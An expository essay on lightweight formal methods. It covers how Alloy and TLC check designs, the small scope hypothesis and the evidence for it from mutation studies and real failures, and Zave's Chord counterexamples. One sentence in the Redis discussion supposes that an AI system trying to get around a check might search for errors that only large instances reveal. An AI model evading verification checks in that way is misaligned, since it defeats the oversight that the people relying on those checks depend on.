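The term "lightweight formal methods" has come to cover more kinds of work since 1996. In *6.894 introduction*, a lecture at MIT, Jackson (2005) gave three examples: Alloy, Microsoft's model checking of Windows device drivers, and the work of Praxis, which combined formal specifications with automated analysis of code. Praxis had built the air traffic display system by refining an abstract specification into more detailed ones, which is very different from modelling only the riskiest part of a design and searching it for errors.

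Zamansky, Spichkova and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods*, looked at how researchers used the term. They searched Google Scholar for titles containing the phrase, found 36 entries, and kept 14 after removing unpublished papers and work on education. Eight of the 14 in their table use Alloy (their text says seven), and several of these give no other reason for calling their work lightweight. Other researchers used the term differently. One wanted specifiers to avoid "arcane mathematical notations", the team behind an air-traffic voice system wanted a precise specification without any proofs, and another group meant a model-checking procedure that gives up completeness. None of the 14 papers dealt with partiality in composition, which Jackson and Wing had described as poorly understood. A title search misses engineers who work this way without using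 the phrase, so the review is better evidence about the term than about practice.

The four partialities have shifted in meaning. Zamansky and colleagues credit them to Jackson's 2001 talk, although they appear in Jackson and Wing's 1996 article. They also describe partial analysis as restricting a language until a tool can analyse it, which Jackson and Wing had called partiality in language. For Jackson and Wing, analysis still had to be partial after that restriction, because a sufficiently expressive language is undecidable even if it was designed for tools.

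Zamansky and colleagues treat cost-effectiveness as the reason for choosing lightweight methods and partiality as a result of that choice. They suggest asking at what stage a team will use a method, on which parts of the system, how rigorously, and with which people. One of their examples, cTLA, shows why cost-effectiveness is a better test than partiality. cTLA is a variant of the logic behind TLA+, and specialists have built libraries of cTLA components and proved theorems about them. An engineer who uses a library only has to check that the conditions of its theorems hold and that the components fit together. These checks are usually simple and can be automated. The engineer therefore gets a result that rests on proof with little work, but only if someone has already built a library for that kind of problem.

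By contrast, the Reactive Blocks toolkit for Java hides its model checker behind an "Analyze" button, and any Java programmer can use it after a short training period. It checks for problems such as deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever, but it can't detect errors in the code of individual operations, which programmers still have to test. Either tool might be more cost-effective for a given project. Zamansky and colleagues compared them only qualitatively and acknowledged that researchers had done little to measure what formal methods cost and save.

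## How Alloy and TLA+ check a model automatically

Two well-known tools for checking designs automatically are Alloy, which Jackson developed at MIT, and TLC, a model checker for Leslie Lamport's specification language TLA+. An engineer describes a design, states a property and chooses a finite size for the model, and the tool looks for a counterexample. Alloy turns the question into one large logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that finds true/false values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist. TLC starts from the design's initial states and follows every possible step.

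### Alloy's relations

An Alloy design model consists of objects and relations between them. An object is just a name, with no internal structure. A relation is a table whose rows list objects that belong together. A company, for instance, might have these two:

- `dept` has the rows (Ann, Sales), (Bob, Sales) and (Carla, Legal).
- `manager` has the rows (Sales, Dora) and (Legal, Emil).

Alloy treats every value as a relation. A set is a relation with one column, and a single object is a set with one member. As Jackson explained in *Alloy*, this lets one operator, the join, do what takes several operators in other languages. The join is written as a dot. Wherever the last entry of a row in the first relation equals the first entry of a row in the second, it links the two rows and drops the shared entry. If Ann works in Sales and Dora manages it, `Ann.dept` is Sales and `Ann.dept.manager`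 is Dora. `dept.manager` is a relation that pairs everyone with their manager. Joins also work backwards, so `manager.Dora` gives Sales. If Ann worked in two departments, `Ann.dept.manager` would be the set of both managers, and if she worked in none, it would be empty.

Another operator, closure, follows a relation one or more times. If `boss` pairs each person with an immediate boss, `Ann.^boss` is everyone above Ann.

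Everything else in a design model is a constraint. A fact is a constraint that Alloy always assumes, and an assertion is a claim that the designer expects to follow from the facts. An Alloy model has no instructions to run. Without constraints, it allows every arrangement of objects, and each new fact rules some out.

### Turning a check into a formula

Suppose the designer adds the fact that nobody is their own boss, and asserts that nobody appears above themselves anywhere in the chain of command. To check the assertion, Alloy searches for a set of people and a `boss` relation that make every fact true and the assertion false.

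The scope is the limit the designer sets on how many objects of each kind Alloy considers. In a scope of two, the people are at most Ann and Bob, and `boss` has four possible rows. Alloy gives each row a true/false variable:

| | Boss is Ann | Boss is Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | *aa* | *ab* |
| **Bob** | *ba* | *bb* |

*Boolean Compilation of Relational Specifications* (Jackson, 1998) described how to translate the operators. For example, a row belongs to the intersection of two relations if it belongs to both, so the translation connects the two variables with "and". A row belongs to a join if some intermediate object links its two ends, so `boss.boss` contains (Ann, Ann) if *aa* is true, or if *ab* and *ba* are both true. The formula for closure is finite because, with only *n* people, anyone Ann can reach is at most *n* steps away.

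The fact becomes "not *aa*, and not *bb*". The negated assertion becomes "*aa*, or *bb*, or both *ab* and *ba*". The solver has to satisfy both, so *aa* and *bb* must be false, and *ab* and *ba* must therefore be true. Alloy translates this back into a counterexample in which Ann and Bob are each other's boss. The solver didn't have to try all 16 combinations, because the values it settled first forced the others. When nothing is forced, a modern solver typically guesses a value, follows the consequences, and backs up if they contradict each other.

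The designer might then add a fact that no two people are each other's boss. In a scope of two, the formula now has no solution, so the check passes. In a scope of three, the check fails again, because Bob can be Ann's boss, Carla can be Bob's, and Ann can be Carla's.

A relation over *n* objects needs *n* × *n* variables. In a scope of five that is 25 variables, so the relation has 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible values. Jackson's example of a very small design has five such relations, which makes 125 variables and about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> combinations. A program that tried a billion per second would need about 10<sup>21</sup> years. Raising the scope to six adds 55 variables and multiplies the number of combinations by 3.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

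No known algorithm solves every formula of this size quickly, but solvers handle most formulas that come up in practice, usually after examining a tiny part of the space. Alloy also reduces the search through symmetry breaking. Since objects are only names, swapping Ann and Bob throughout a counterexample gives another one from which the designer learns nothing new. The names of five interchangeable objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Alloy adds constraints that exclude many of these duplicates, so the solver doesn't have to rule them out one by one.

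### The browser-origin example

Jackson's main example in *Alloy* is cross-site request forgery, an attack on users who are logged in to a website. A malicious script on another page makes the user's browser send a hidden request to that site. The browser automatically attaches the user's login cookies, so the site treats the request as genuine. One early vulnerability of this kind let an attacker change the delivery address on a DVD rental account.

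One proposed defence was for browsers to label each request with its origin, so that a server could refuse requests from suspicious origins. Jackson's 44-line model of this defence simplifies one from a real security study. Its objects are endpoints, which are either clients (browsers) or servers, and web events, which are either requests or responses. Relations record each event's sender, receiver and origin, which response answers which request, and which further requests a response contains. The browser sends these embedded requests automatically when it loads the response. A redirect sends the browser to another server, so Jackson modelled it as a response with an embedded request.

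The facts set the origins as follows:

- A request that isn't embedded in anything originates with the client that sends it.
- An embedded request has the same origin as the response that contains it.
- An ordinary response originates with the server that sends it, but a redirect has the same origin as the request it answers.

Jackson also needed a way to state who was responsible for a request, whatever its label. He added a relation called `causes`, which is not part of the browser's mechanism. A server causes every event it sends and every request embedded in a response it causes.

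The assertion is that no attack exists. More precisely, there are no servers *good* and *bad* that meet all of these conditions:

- *Good* accepts a request only if its origin is *good* itself or the client that sent it.
- No request to *bad* originates with a client, which rules out users who choose to visit *bad*.
- *Bad* causes some request to *good*.

Jackson ran the check in a scope of five, which allows up to five endpoints and five web events. On a 2012 laptop, Alloy found this counterexample in 30 milliseconds:

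| Event | Sender and receiver | Origin | Server that caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Client to *good* | Client | None |
| 2. Response to event 1 | *Good* to client | *Good* | *Good* |
| 3. Request embedded in event 2 | Client to *bad* | *Good* | *Good* |
| 4. Redirect in answer to event 3 | *Bad* to client | *Good* | *Bad* |
| 5. Request embedded in event 4 | Client to *good* | *Good* | *Bad* |

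*Good* accepts event 5 because the label names *good* as the origin, although *bad* caused the event. The fault is in the rule for redirects, which gives the origin of event 3 to a response from *bad*. Updating the origin after each redirect would fail for sites that forward visitors to any address in a link (open redirection). Jackson wrote that a better solution is to list the whole chain of endpoints.

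The smallest attack in this design model takes five events, so the same check would have passed in a scope of four. Because the user didn't choose to contact *bad*, the request to *bad* must be embedded in an earlier response, which itself answers a request. The other two events are the reply from *bad* and the forged request.

Jackson's first run also returned counterexamples that were no use to him. In one, a response contained the request it was answering. He had not noticed that his facts allowed this, so he added a fact to forbid it. The design model does not represent time, and the order of events comes only from which response answers or contains which request.

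### What "no counterexample found" means

If the solver finds that the formula has no solution, the assertion holds in every arrangement of objects that fits within the scope and satisfies the facts. This proves the assertion for those sizes but gives no logical guarantee for even one more object, as the chain of command showed when the scope went from two to three. Designers who trust a passed check beyond its scope are relying on Jackson's small scope hypothesis.

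The result also depends on the facts. If they contradict each other, no arrangement satisfies them and every check passes.

Jackson (2004), in *analyzable models for software design*, called Alloy's analysis sound because it raises no false alarms, but added that it "can't prove anything". Soundness more often means never passing a faulty system, and Alloy meets that definition only within the scope it checks.

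A scope normally sets a maximum, so a check with five objects also covers four, three and so on. *Alloy meets TLA+* (Macedo and Cunha, 2016) points out an exception. Alloy users used to describe behaviour over time by adding an ordered set of moments to the design model, and Alloy's built-in ordering always uses exactly as many moments as the scope specifies. A check with ten moments can therefore miss a counterexample that takes five and can't be extended to ten, so the user has to try each length in turn.

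### States and steps in TLA+

TLA+ is built around change over time. A state gives a value to every variable. The initial condition is a formula that says which states the system may start in, and the next-state relation is a formula that says which steps it may take. The two-process counter looks like this in TLA+:

```
EXTENDS Naturals, FiniteSets
CONSTANT Proc
VARIABLES counter, copy, stage

Init == /\ counter = 0
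        /\ copy  = [p \in Proc |-> 0]
        /\ stage = [p \in Proc |-> "ready"]

Read(p) == /\ stage[p] = "ready"
           /\ copy'  = [copy EXCEPT ![p] = counter]
           /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "read"]
           /\ counter' = counter

Write(p) == /\ stage[p] = "read"
            /\ counter' = copy[p] + 1
            /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
            /\ copy' = copy

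Next == \E p \in Proc : Read(p) \/ Write(p)

Correct == (\A p \in Proc : stage[p] = "done")
              => counter = Cardinality(Proc)
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there is", `\A` means "for all", and `=>` means "implies". A variable with a prime, such as `counter'`, stands for that variable's value after the step. `Read(p)` is therefore a statement about two successive states. It is true if process *p* was ready before the step, its private copy afterwards equals the counter, the process has moved on to the next stage, and nothing else has changed. `Next` allows any process to read or write whenever its stage permits. `Correct` is the property that should be an invariant.

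The specification allows `Proc`, the set of processes, to be any finite set, so a proof about every number of processes can start from the same text.

Lamport designed TLA+ with proofs in mind. It includes first-order logic and the set theory that mathematicians use as a foundation. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes it as meant for expressiveness and ease of reasoning, "not model checking". Yu, Lamport and two colleagues had spent two person-years on a specification and partial proof for a multiprocessor's memory protocol. They realised that a model checker could test the invariants they were trying to prove, but the input languages of the existing checkers SMV and Murphi were too primitive for their formulas. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled warning Yu that a model checker for TLA+ would be impossible. Yu wrote one anyway, and it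 succeeded beyond Lamport's "most optimistic hopes".

TLA+ thus came from outside Jackson and Wing's programme, and its history counts against part of their argument. TLC was an afterthought to one of the most expressive specification languages in use, yet it does much more than type checking. Jackson and Wing had argued that a language must be restricted if tools are to analyse it, and that tools added afterwards could do little more than check types.

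Yu restricted TLC to specifications from which it can compute the initial states and the possible next states. TLC cannot use a formula that describes the next state without giving it a finite list of candidates to try. According to Yu and colleagues, most specifications of actual designs still meet this restriction. The engineers who wrote one early specification received only one instruction to make it work with TLC, which was to write "there is an *x* in the set *S*" instead of an unrestricted "there is an *x*".

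### How TLC searches

The user first turns the specification into a finite instance. A configuration file gives each constant a value, such as `Proc = {A, B}`, and names the invariants to check. Some variables can still grow without limit, such as a queue of waiting messages, so the user can add a constraint like "no queue holds more than three messages". TLC checks the states that break the constraint but doesn't explore beyond them.

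TLC then keeps two collections, a record of every state it has seen and a queue of states whose next steps it hasn't yet examined. It checks the initial states and puts them in both. After that it repeats these steps:

1. Take the state at the front of the queue and compute every state that can follow it.
2. Ignore any that TLC has seen before.
3. Check the invariants in each new state, and stop with an error if one fails.
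4. Record the new state, with a pointer to the state it came from, and put it at the back of the queue.

TLC adds new states to the back of the queue, so it searches breadth-first, examining every state it can reach in one step before any that needs two, and so on. When an invariant fails, TLC follows the pointers back to the start and prints the path, which is as short as possible, at least when TLC runs as a single thread. If the queue empties, TLC has checked every reachable state of the instance.

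For the counter with two processes, the search proceeds as follows. The last column treats A and B as interchangeable.

| Steps taken | What the new states look like | States | States if A and B are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither process has started | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | One process has read 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | One process has finished, or both have read 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | One has finished, and the other has read either 1 or 0 | 4 | 2 |
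| 4 | Both have finished, and the counter is either 2 or 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 8 |

After four steps, the counter is 2 in two of the three states. These two differ in which process went first, because the first process still holds a copy of 0 and the second holds a copy of 1. If processes discarded their copies after writing, these two would be the same state, and the total number of states would be 12.

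The bad state, in which both processes have finished and the counter is 1, first appears after four steps, when both processes have read and then both have written. If TLC always tries A's steps before B's, this is the twelfth state it finds, and it stops there. With the lock added, each process takes four steps and the instance has 17 reachable states, none of which violates the invariant. TLC would still report the final states as deadlocks, because it normally does so for any state with no next step. Here the processes have finished, so the user turns that check off.

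TLC can use symmetry as Alloy does, but the user has to declare which values are interchangeable. In the unlocked counter, swapping A and B leaves three of the 13 states unchanged and turns the other ten into one another in five pairs. Counting each pair once leaves eight states. With more processes, the reduction can be much larger.

TLC saves space by recording each state it has seen as a 64-bit fingerprint, a number computed from the state's contents. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the later one as already seen and skips it, along with anything reachable only through it. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any such clash among *N* states is about *N*<sup>2</sup>/2<sup>65</sup>. For ten million states that is about three in a million. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, reported a largest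 search of about 900 million states, for which the chance is about 2%. A clash hides an error only if every path to the error passes through a skipped state, so a wrong answer is less likely than a clash. A clean result from TLC is still a proof only if no clash has hidden a violation.

The more important limit is that TLC checks a finite instance, so a clean result applies only to that instance, just as a clean result from Alloy applies only within its scope. Within the instance, however, TLC does not limit the length of a run.

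TLC also checks liveness properties, such as the requirement that both processes eventually finish. The 1999 version couldn't do this, but by 2002 TLC could.

### Rich structure or long runs

Alloy works best when the difficulty lies in how objects are connected. Many network protocols are meant to work on any network, so finding a flaw may require finding both a bad sequence of events and a network where it can happen. There are 2<sup>*n*×*n*</sup> ways to connect *n* nodes. Alloy treats the connections as variables that the solver fills in, while TLC has to list every network as a separate starting state.

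Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with a specification of the memory rules for Alpha processors. One of its variables was a relation over all requests the processors had made so far, and TLC found the possible next values by listing every such relation. Two requests allow 16 relations, but six allow about 69 billion. TLC could cover only two processors making at most one request each in a reasonable time, although that search still found an error in the specification.

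Behaviour over time is harder for Alloy to check. In the older style of modelling, each relation that can change needs an extra column to record the moment. A binary relation over five objects has 25 variables at one moment and 750 over a run of 30 moments, all in the same formula. In TLC, a long run adds work only when it reaches new states, so TLC suits designs like the counter, in which each state is simple and errors come from the order of many small steps. In 2019 Jackson acknowledged in *Alloy* that the tool's analyses were still typically limited to short runs.

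Macedo and Cunha compared the tools on a design that is hard in both ways, a hotel whose door locks have no connection to the front desk. Each room has its own sequence of keys. A lock opens for its current key or for the next key in the sequence, and using the next key makes the old one invalid. The design should let only a room's registered occupant enter, but this can happen:

1. The first guest checks in and receives key 1, but doesn't go to the room.
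2. The first guest checks out and keeps the key.
3. The second guest checks in and receives key 2.
4. The first guest opens the door with key 1, which is still the next key the lock expects.

With four keys and up to four guests and four rooms, Alloy found this flaw in less than a second, while TLC took 415 seconds. TLC had to generate 18,960 starting states, one for each way of choosing the guests and rooms and distributing the keys. Alloy's symmetry breaking cut these to 520. At smaller sizes TLC was faster. Macedo and Cunha repaired the design by requiring guests to enter their rooms immediately after checking in, and neither tool then found a violation. TLC's result covered runs of any length, while Alloy's covered runs of up to 30 moments. This was one example on the 2016 versions of the tools, so the difference in speed may not be the same for other designs, though its cause probably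 applies to them too.

In the hotel example, a user can also easily choose an instance that hides the error. A TLA+ constant has one exact value, while an Alloy scope is usually a maximum. If a TLC user asks for three rooms and three keys, each room gets one key, no second guest can receive a new one, and TLC finds no error. Macedo and Cunha avoided this by making the sets of guests and rooms variables whose values TLC chooses at the start and never changes. Alloy users can make a similar mistake with time, since any check with fewer than five moments misses the error.

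### From Nitpick to Alloy 6

Alloy's predecessor was a checker called Nitpick. (A later Isabelle tool of the same name uses Alloy's engine.) In *Elements of style*, Jackson and Damon (1996) used Nitpick to check the design of a word processor's style feature. They wrote the design in a subset of Z, and Nitpick went through all possible cases within finite bounds until a property failed. Another version used the kind of compact formulas that McMillan had introduced for hardware, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *Nitpick*.

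Listing cases soon became too slow, even when many could be skipped. Jackson noted in 1998 that adding one relation over three objects multiplies the number of cases by 512, so he turned to SAT solvers. These solvers needed their input as a list of conditions that must all hold, each offering several alternatives. Translating directly into this form ran out of memory on realistic specifications, so Jackson split the formulas into cases and added temporary variables to stand for parts of them.

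The early solver WalkSAT improved a guess by changing one variable at a time. It could find a counterexample but couldn't show that none existed. Later solvers such as Chaff can do both, so a check that passes with one of them proves that there is no counterexample within the scope.

Alloy took its notation from Z and the idea of automatic analysis from SMV. It had no built-in notion of time until Alloy 6, released in November 2021. In *Announcing Alloy 6!*, Jackson called the old method of adding a time column and extra code to every design model "pretty annoying". Designers can now mark a relation as changeable, refer to its next value with a prime mark, as in TLA+, and write "always" and "eventually" directly. Julien Brunel, David Chemouil, Alcino Cunha and Nuno Macedo contributed these features from Electrum, their earlier extension of Alloy.

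An Alloy 6 counterexample is an infinite run that eventually repeats itself. AlloyTools' *Alloy 6* explains that, by default, the search covers runs of at most ten steps, counting the one that loops back. The user can also remove the limit on steps and pass the problem to NuSMV or nuXmv, two separate model checkers. The scope still limits the number of objects, so the number of states is finite and the search must in principle end, though it may run out of time or memory. The documentation recommends trying this unbounded search on small models, once a bounded search finds no more errors. This means Alloy can now give the same kind of guarantee as TLC, covering runs of any length for a fixed number of objects.

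Volunteers and researchers maintain Alloy as an open-source project. The latest release on the *Alloy* website in mid-2026 was version 6.2.0, from January 2025. According to AlloyTools' *Alloy 6.2.0 released!*, it added a command-line interface and extended the unbounded search to the whole language. Earlier versions had rejected some design models that used integers.

### Apalache and the TLA+ proof system

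TLA+ users can now also use a constraint solver. *TLA+ model checking made symbolic* (2019) presents Apalache, which translates a TLA+ specification into formulas for Z3, a solver that handles integers and other data as well as true/false variables. In its basic mode, Apalache checks all runs up to a chosen length, much like Alloy.

Apalache can also check an inductive invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that no single step can make false. For the locked counter, the user would supply the three statements about the lock, the counter and the private copies. The solver then has to consider only one arbitrary step, and the result covers runs of any length, though only for the number of processes in the instance. The user still has to find a property strong enough to pass the check.

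Bounded search slows down sharply as runs get longer. Igor Konnov, who leads Apalache's development, described two newer ways around this at a TLA+ meeting in April 2026. In one, Apalache picks the order of actions at random and leaves only the data to the solver. This no longer covers every run, but it reaches deeper into the design, and *Interactive symbolic testing with TLA+, Apalache, and LLMs* (Konnov, 2026) reports that it finds bugs faster. In the other, engineers write their own scripts to steer the search.

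A proof for every number of processes requires the TLA+ proof system. It came from a partnership between Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria around 2010, when a revision of TLA+ added a language for writing proofs. The user breaks the proof into steps, and the system sends each one to automatic provers, including Z3 and Isabelle. An engineer can therefore use TLC to find mistakes in a specification and then try to prove it correct, as Yu and colleagues had wanted from the start.

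All three TLA+ tools are still in use, but few people maintain them. Andrew Helwer, one of the developers, described their condition in *The current state of TLA⁺ development* (2025), on his website ahelwer.ca. Work on the proof system slowed dramatically after Inria's funding ended in the late 2010s, and work on Apalache slowed when the company Informal Systems spun it out in late 2024. TLC and the parser it relies on had three regular contributors, none of them original authors, maintaining a large codebase about 25 years old. The TLA+ Foundation, a non-profit, now pays for some of the development.

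Helwer estimated that TLC examines about a million states per minute and thought a redesign might make it a thousand times faster. In a later article, *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (ahelwer.ca, 2026), he called visiting states one by one technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, when symbolic methods overtook it. Processor designers he had met found it laughable that anyone still used the method. He thought it survived because engineers understand it. Almost any programmer can follow a breadth-first search, estimate how long it will take, and shrink the instance if that is too long. With a constraint solver, a small change to a formula can turn a check that took less than a second into one that never finishes, and the user may have no idea why.

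## Do small bounds catch most errors?

An engineer who shrinks an instance until the tool can finish assumes that any error will still appear in the smaller instance. Jackson's small scope hypothesis is that this assumption usually holds. Advocates of complete proof can accept that small examples reveal many errors. The disagreement is over how many errors they miss and whether engineers can tolerate those.

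The hypothesis is that a high proportion of the false claims designers make about their designs have a counterexample small enough to fit within a scope that a tool can search completely. This is a claim about errors in general, so one error that needs a large counterexample doesn't refute the hypothesis, and the hypothesis guarantees nothing about any particular design.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a claim that passes a check may well be false. Suppose designers make 1,000 claims, 900 of them false, and the tool catches 95% of the false ones. It misses 45, and the 100 true claims also pass, so 31% of the claims that pass are false. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, the figure would be about 0.6%. A claim that passes is therefore much less likely to be false late in a design, after the designer has fixed most of the errors, than at the start.

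### A table that breaks on its ninth entry

Suppose a design stores entries in a table with eight slots, and the designer forgot to handle a full table, so a ninth entry overwrites the first. The designer claims that a lookup always finds an entry stored earlier. The tool checks every case with up to five entries and finds no counterexample. Raising the limit to eight still produces none, because a counterexample needs at least nine entries.

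The designer could model a table with two slots instead, and three entries would reveal the error. But this only helps a designer who suspects that the capacity matters.

No single scope is safe for every design because, whatever the scope, a table with that many slots would hide the same error. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) proved that no tool can always determine whether a given scope is large enough, even for a simple kind of logic program.

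They start by supposing that a procedure could always determine whether agreement between two programs on all inputs up to some size guarantees that they agree on every input. To find out whether the two programs are equivalent, one could then run both on all the small inputs. If the results differ, the programs aren't equivalent. If the results agree, the procedure determines whether the programs agree on every input. But earlier work had proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence for these programs, so no such procedure exists. Since a general proof is out of reach, researchers have to test the hypothesis by counting errors.

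### Planting errors and counting them

One way to measure this is to plant errors in a correct program, creating faulty versions called mutants, and count how many a bounded search catches. Andoni, Daniliuc, Khurshid and Marinov described such an experiment in an unpublished 2002 draft, and Marinov, Andoni and colleagues give a fuller account in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*. They used ten Java data structures, including search trees, linked lists and heaps, and generated between 205 and 297 mutants of each. A typical mutation replaced "<" with "<=", or one variable with another.

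The team then ran the original and the mutants on every valid input up to a given scope. For trees, a scope of six allows up to six nodes and six different values. A mutant counted as caught if it gave a different output from the original, damaged the data structure, took far too long or ran out of memory.

At the largest scopes reported, which were five or seven depending on the structure, the tests caught more than 90% of the mutants for eight of the ten structures. The other two were at 89% and 90%. Some mutants can't be caught because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For one of those two structures, the Fibonacci heap, every surviving mutant the team inspected was of this kind. The team couldn't determine whether the same was true for the other, Java's TreeMap, but its surviving mutants also passed every test at scope eight. For five of the ten structures, the catch rate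 was still rising between the last two scopes, so a few real errors may have needed larger inputs.

One mutant shows how an error can depend on size. The original program removes an entry from a search tree by walking down a branch one node at a time, but the mutant always goes back to the same node near the top. The two programs behave identically when the walk has only one step, and a second step requires a tree with at least five nodes. With five nodes, the mutant loops forever. Tests on smaller trees had already executed every line of the removal code, so a tester who stopped at full code coverage would have missed the error.

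Marinov and colleagues also tested whether a few large inputs do better than many small ones. They took a random sample from one scope, with as many inputs as the complete set from the next smaller scope. The random sample caught fewer mutants than the complete smaller set for five structures, the same number for three, and more for two. These results give some support to Jackson and Wing's view that exhaustive search on small cases isn't just a weaker form of testing.

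Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 benchmark problems in answer-set programming, where the programmer writes rules that describe a solution and a solver finds it. They generated up to 300 mutants per problem, each with one change, and measured scope by the number of different constants in the input. Small scopes eventually caught nearly all the mutants that differed from the original, but for some problems the catch rate rose very suddenly:

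| Problem | Mutants caught at each scope |
|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at 5, 77% at 6, 78% at 7 |
| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Extracting information with a grammar | 26% at 11, 47% at 12, 75% at 13 |

Testing the labyrinth program at scope seven would have covered trillions of inputs and found almost no errors. A scope that is one too small can be nearly useless, and a tester can't tell this from a clean result. Oetsch and colleagues found a useful starting point, which is the number of constants already in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. Every program they tested needed a scope a few constants larger than this.

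In both experiments, the researchers used the original program as the test oracle, the standard for deciding whether an output is right, so they could detect any difference in output. A designer checking a new design has no correct version to compare it with, only the properties that someone thought to write down. A 2025 re-evaluation of answer-set programs used actual test oracles instead. Small scopes could still reveal a high proportion of errors, but the results depended on the benchmark, and reliable scores required a suitable oracle.

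Planted errors are good for measuring how detection improves with scope, because the researcher knows how many there are, but they are much weaker evidence about what proportion of real errors are small. A mutant differs from a correct program by only one or two symbols, which is a different sort of mistake from a designer forgetting that machines can fail. The usual defence is that tests which catch simple errors tend to catch complicated ones too, but researchers disagree about how well a test suite's score on mutants predicts its success on real faults. Much of the literature reports a strong correlation, though some researchers found only a weak one after controlling for the number of tests. The number of tests matters here because it always grows with scope. For the search tree, going from scope six to seven raised the number of inputs from 8,772 to 41,300.

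### Real failures on three machines

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. For each failure, they found the smallest number of machines, or nodes, needed to reproduce it.

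| Nodes | All failures | Failures affecting all or most users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% |
| At most 2 | 84% | 86% |
| At most 3 | 98% | 98% |

These systems typically run on far more than three nodes, and their developers had tested them heavily. Yuan and colleagues also found that 90% of the failures needed no more than three input events, such as writing a file or starting a service. When a failure needed several events, their order mattered 88% of the time.

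In one HDFS failure, a user uploads a block of data when only one storage machine is running. The coordinating machine records a task to copy version 100 of the block to a second machine later. The user then appends to the block, making it version 101, but the task still specifies version 100. When a second storage machine starts, the coordinator tells the first to send it version 100. The first machine rejects the request because it has version 101, so the block never gets its second copy and a disk failure could destroy it. The failure takes three machines, one block and three events, and a model checker that tries every order of events would find it easily if the design model included version numbers.

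This is better evidence for the hypothesis than planted errors are, but a failure that needs only three machines may need an Alloy scope larger than three, because a design model also has to represent things like blocks, messages and moments in time. The sample may also favour failures that need few machines, since developers had to confirm each one, and a failure that appears only on a thousand machines is probably harder to diagnose.

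The one failure of that size in the sample was in Redis, which hung when simultaneous client connections exceeded the operating system's limit. Reproducing the failure took more than 1,024 nodes. It is the same kind of error as the full table, but in a production system. The hypothesis allows for a few such cases if they arise by accident, but an attacker, or an AI system trying to get around a check, might search for them.

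### When a small check is a proof

For some classes of design, a bounded check proves a claim for every size. Suppose a designer claims that if *x* is senior to *y*, and *y* is senior to *z*, then *x* is senior to *z*. Suppose also that the claim and all the facts have the form "for all objects", followed by a condition on how those objects are related. Any counterexample, however large, contains three objects that violate the claim. If all the other objects are deleted, those three still violate the claim, and the facts still hold, because whatever is true of all objects is true of any selection of them. So if a counterexample exists, one exists with at most three objects, and a check that finds none in a scope of three proves the claim.

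Logicians call results like this small-model theorems. The argument fails if a fact requires something to exist, such as "every employee has a mentor", because deleting objects may delete the mentor. It also fails for closure, which follows a relation any number of times. If ten people form a circle in the chain of command, each is indirectly their own boss, but removing one person breaks the circle. Similarly, Oetsch and colleagues' impossibility result covers programs with recursion, which can follow a relation in this way, but they conjectured that a small-scope theorem holds for programs without it.

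Cutoff theorems can justify small bounds for systems of many similar processes. If a property holds for every system size up to the cutoff, it holds for all larger sizes. Zave (2015), in *How to Make Chord Correct*, cites a theorem by Emerson and Namjoshi about processes arranged in a ring. If a property concerns only adjacent pairs, a ring of four is enough to reveal any counterexample. But no algorithm can supply a cutoff for every system and property, because checking all sizes up to the cutoff would then determine whether the property holds for every number of processes, which is undecidable in general.

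### The Chord protocol

Zave cited the theorem because she was trying to repair Chord, a protocol for storing data across many computers without a central server. Its designers published it in 2001 in a paper that became one of the most cited in computer science and won an award ten years later. They listed "provable correctness" among Chord's distinguishing features.

Each member of a Chord network has a number, and the members form a ring in numerical order, with the highest followed by the lowest. A member keeps a pointer to its successor, the next member in the ring, and one or more backups in case the successor fails. It regularly queries its successor for the member just before that successor. If a new member has joined between the two, the reply identifies it, and the older member adopts it as its successor. Members can join or fail at any time, so some pointers are usually out of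 date. The protocol is correct if, once joins and failures stop, it eventually repairs the ring so that every member can reach every other.

In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), Zave described the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy, with the same assumptions about failures as the original papers. She examined seven properties that its designers had claimed were invariants. None held for the 2001 version. A later published version satisfied one, but was still incorrect. Violating three of the properties does only temporary harm, such as failed lookups, but violating any of the other four can cut members off permanently.

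One of the four is that the network never splits into separate rings. Zave's counterexample starts with two members, 25 and 60, each with one backup. In a ring of two, two steps from either member lead back to that member, so each is its own backup.

| Stage | Member 25's successor and backup | Member 60's successor and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of two | 60, 25 | 25, 60 |
| 31 and 19 join, but the backups are out of date | 31, 25 | 19, 60 |
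| 31 and 19 fail, and the backups take over | 25 | 60 |

Members 25 and 60 now form two rings of one, and neither has any way to find the other.

This counterexample needs only four members, but it takes many events to set up. Chord's errors fit the hypothesis in their number of members, but not in their number of steps. A typical counterexample in the paper took about 20 events, while Alloy could search only runs of fewer than five, so Zave couldn't find these runs with an automatic search. Instead, she proposed an invariant and had Alloy look for a single event that broke it, then strengthened or weakened the invariant and tried again. When this failed, she worked backwards by hand from a violation to a legitimate starting state, and used Alloy to confirm the run.

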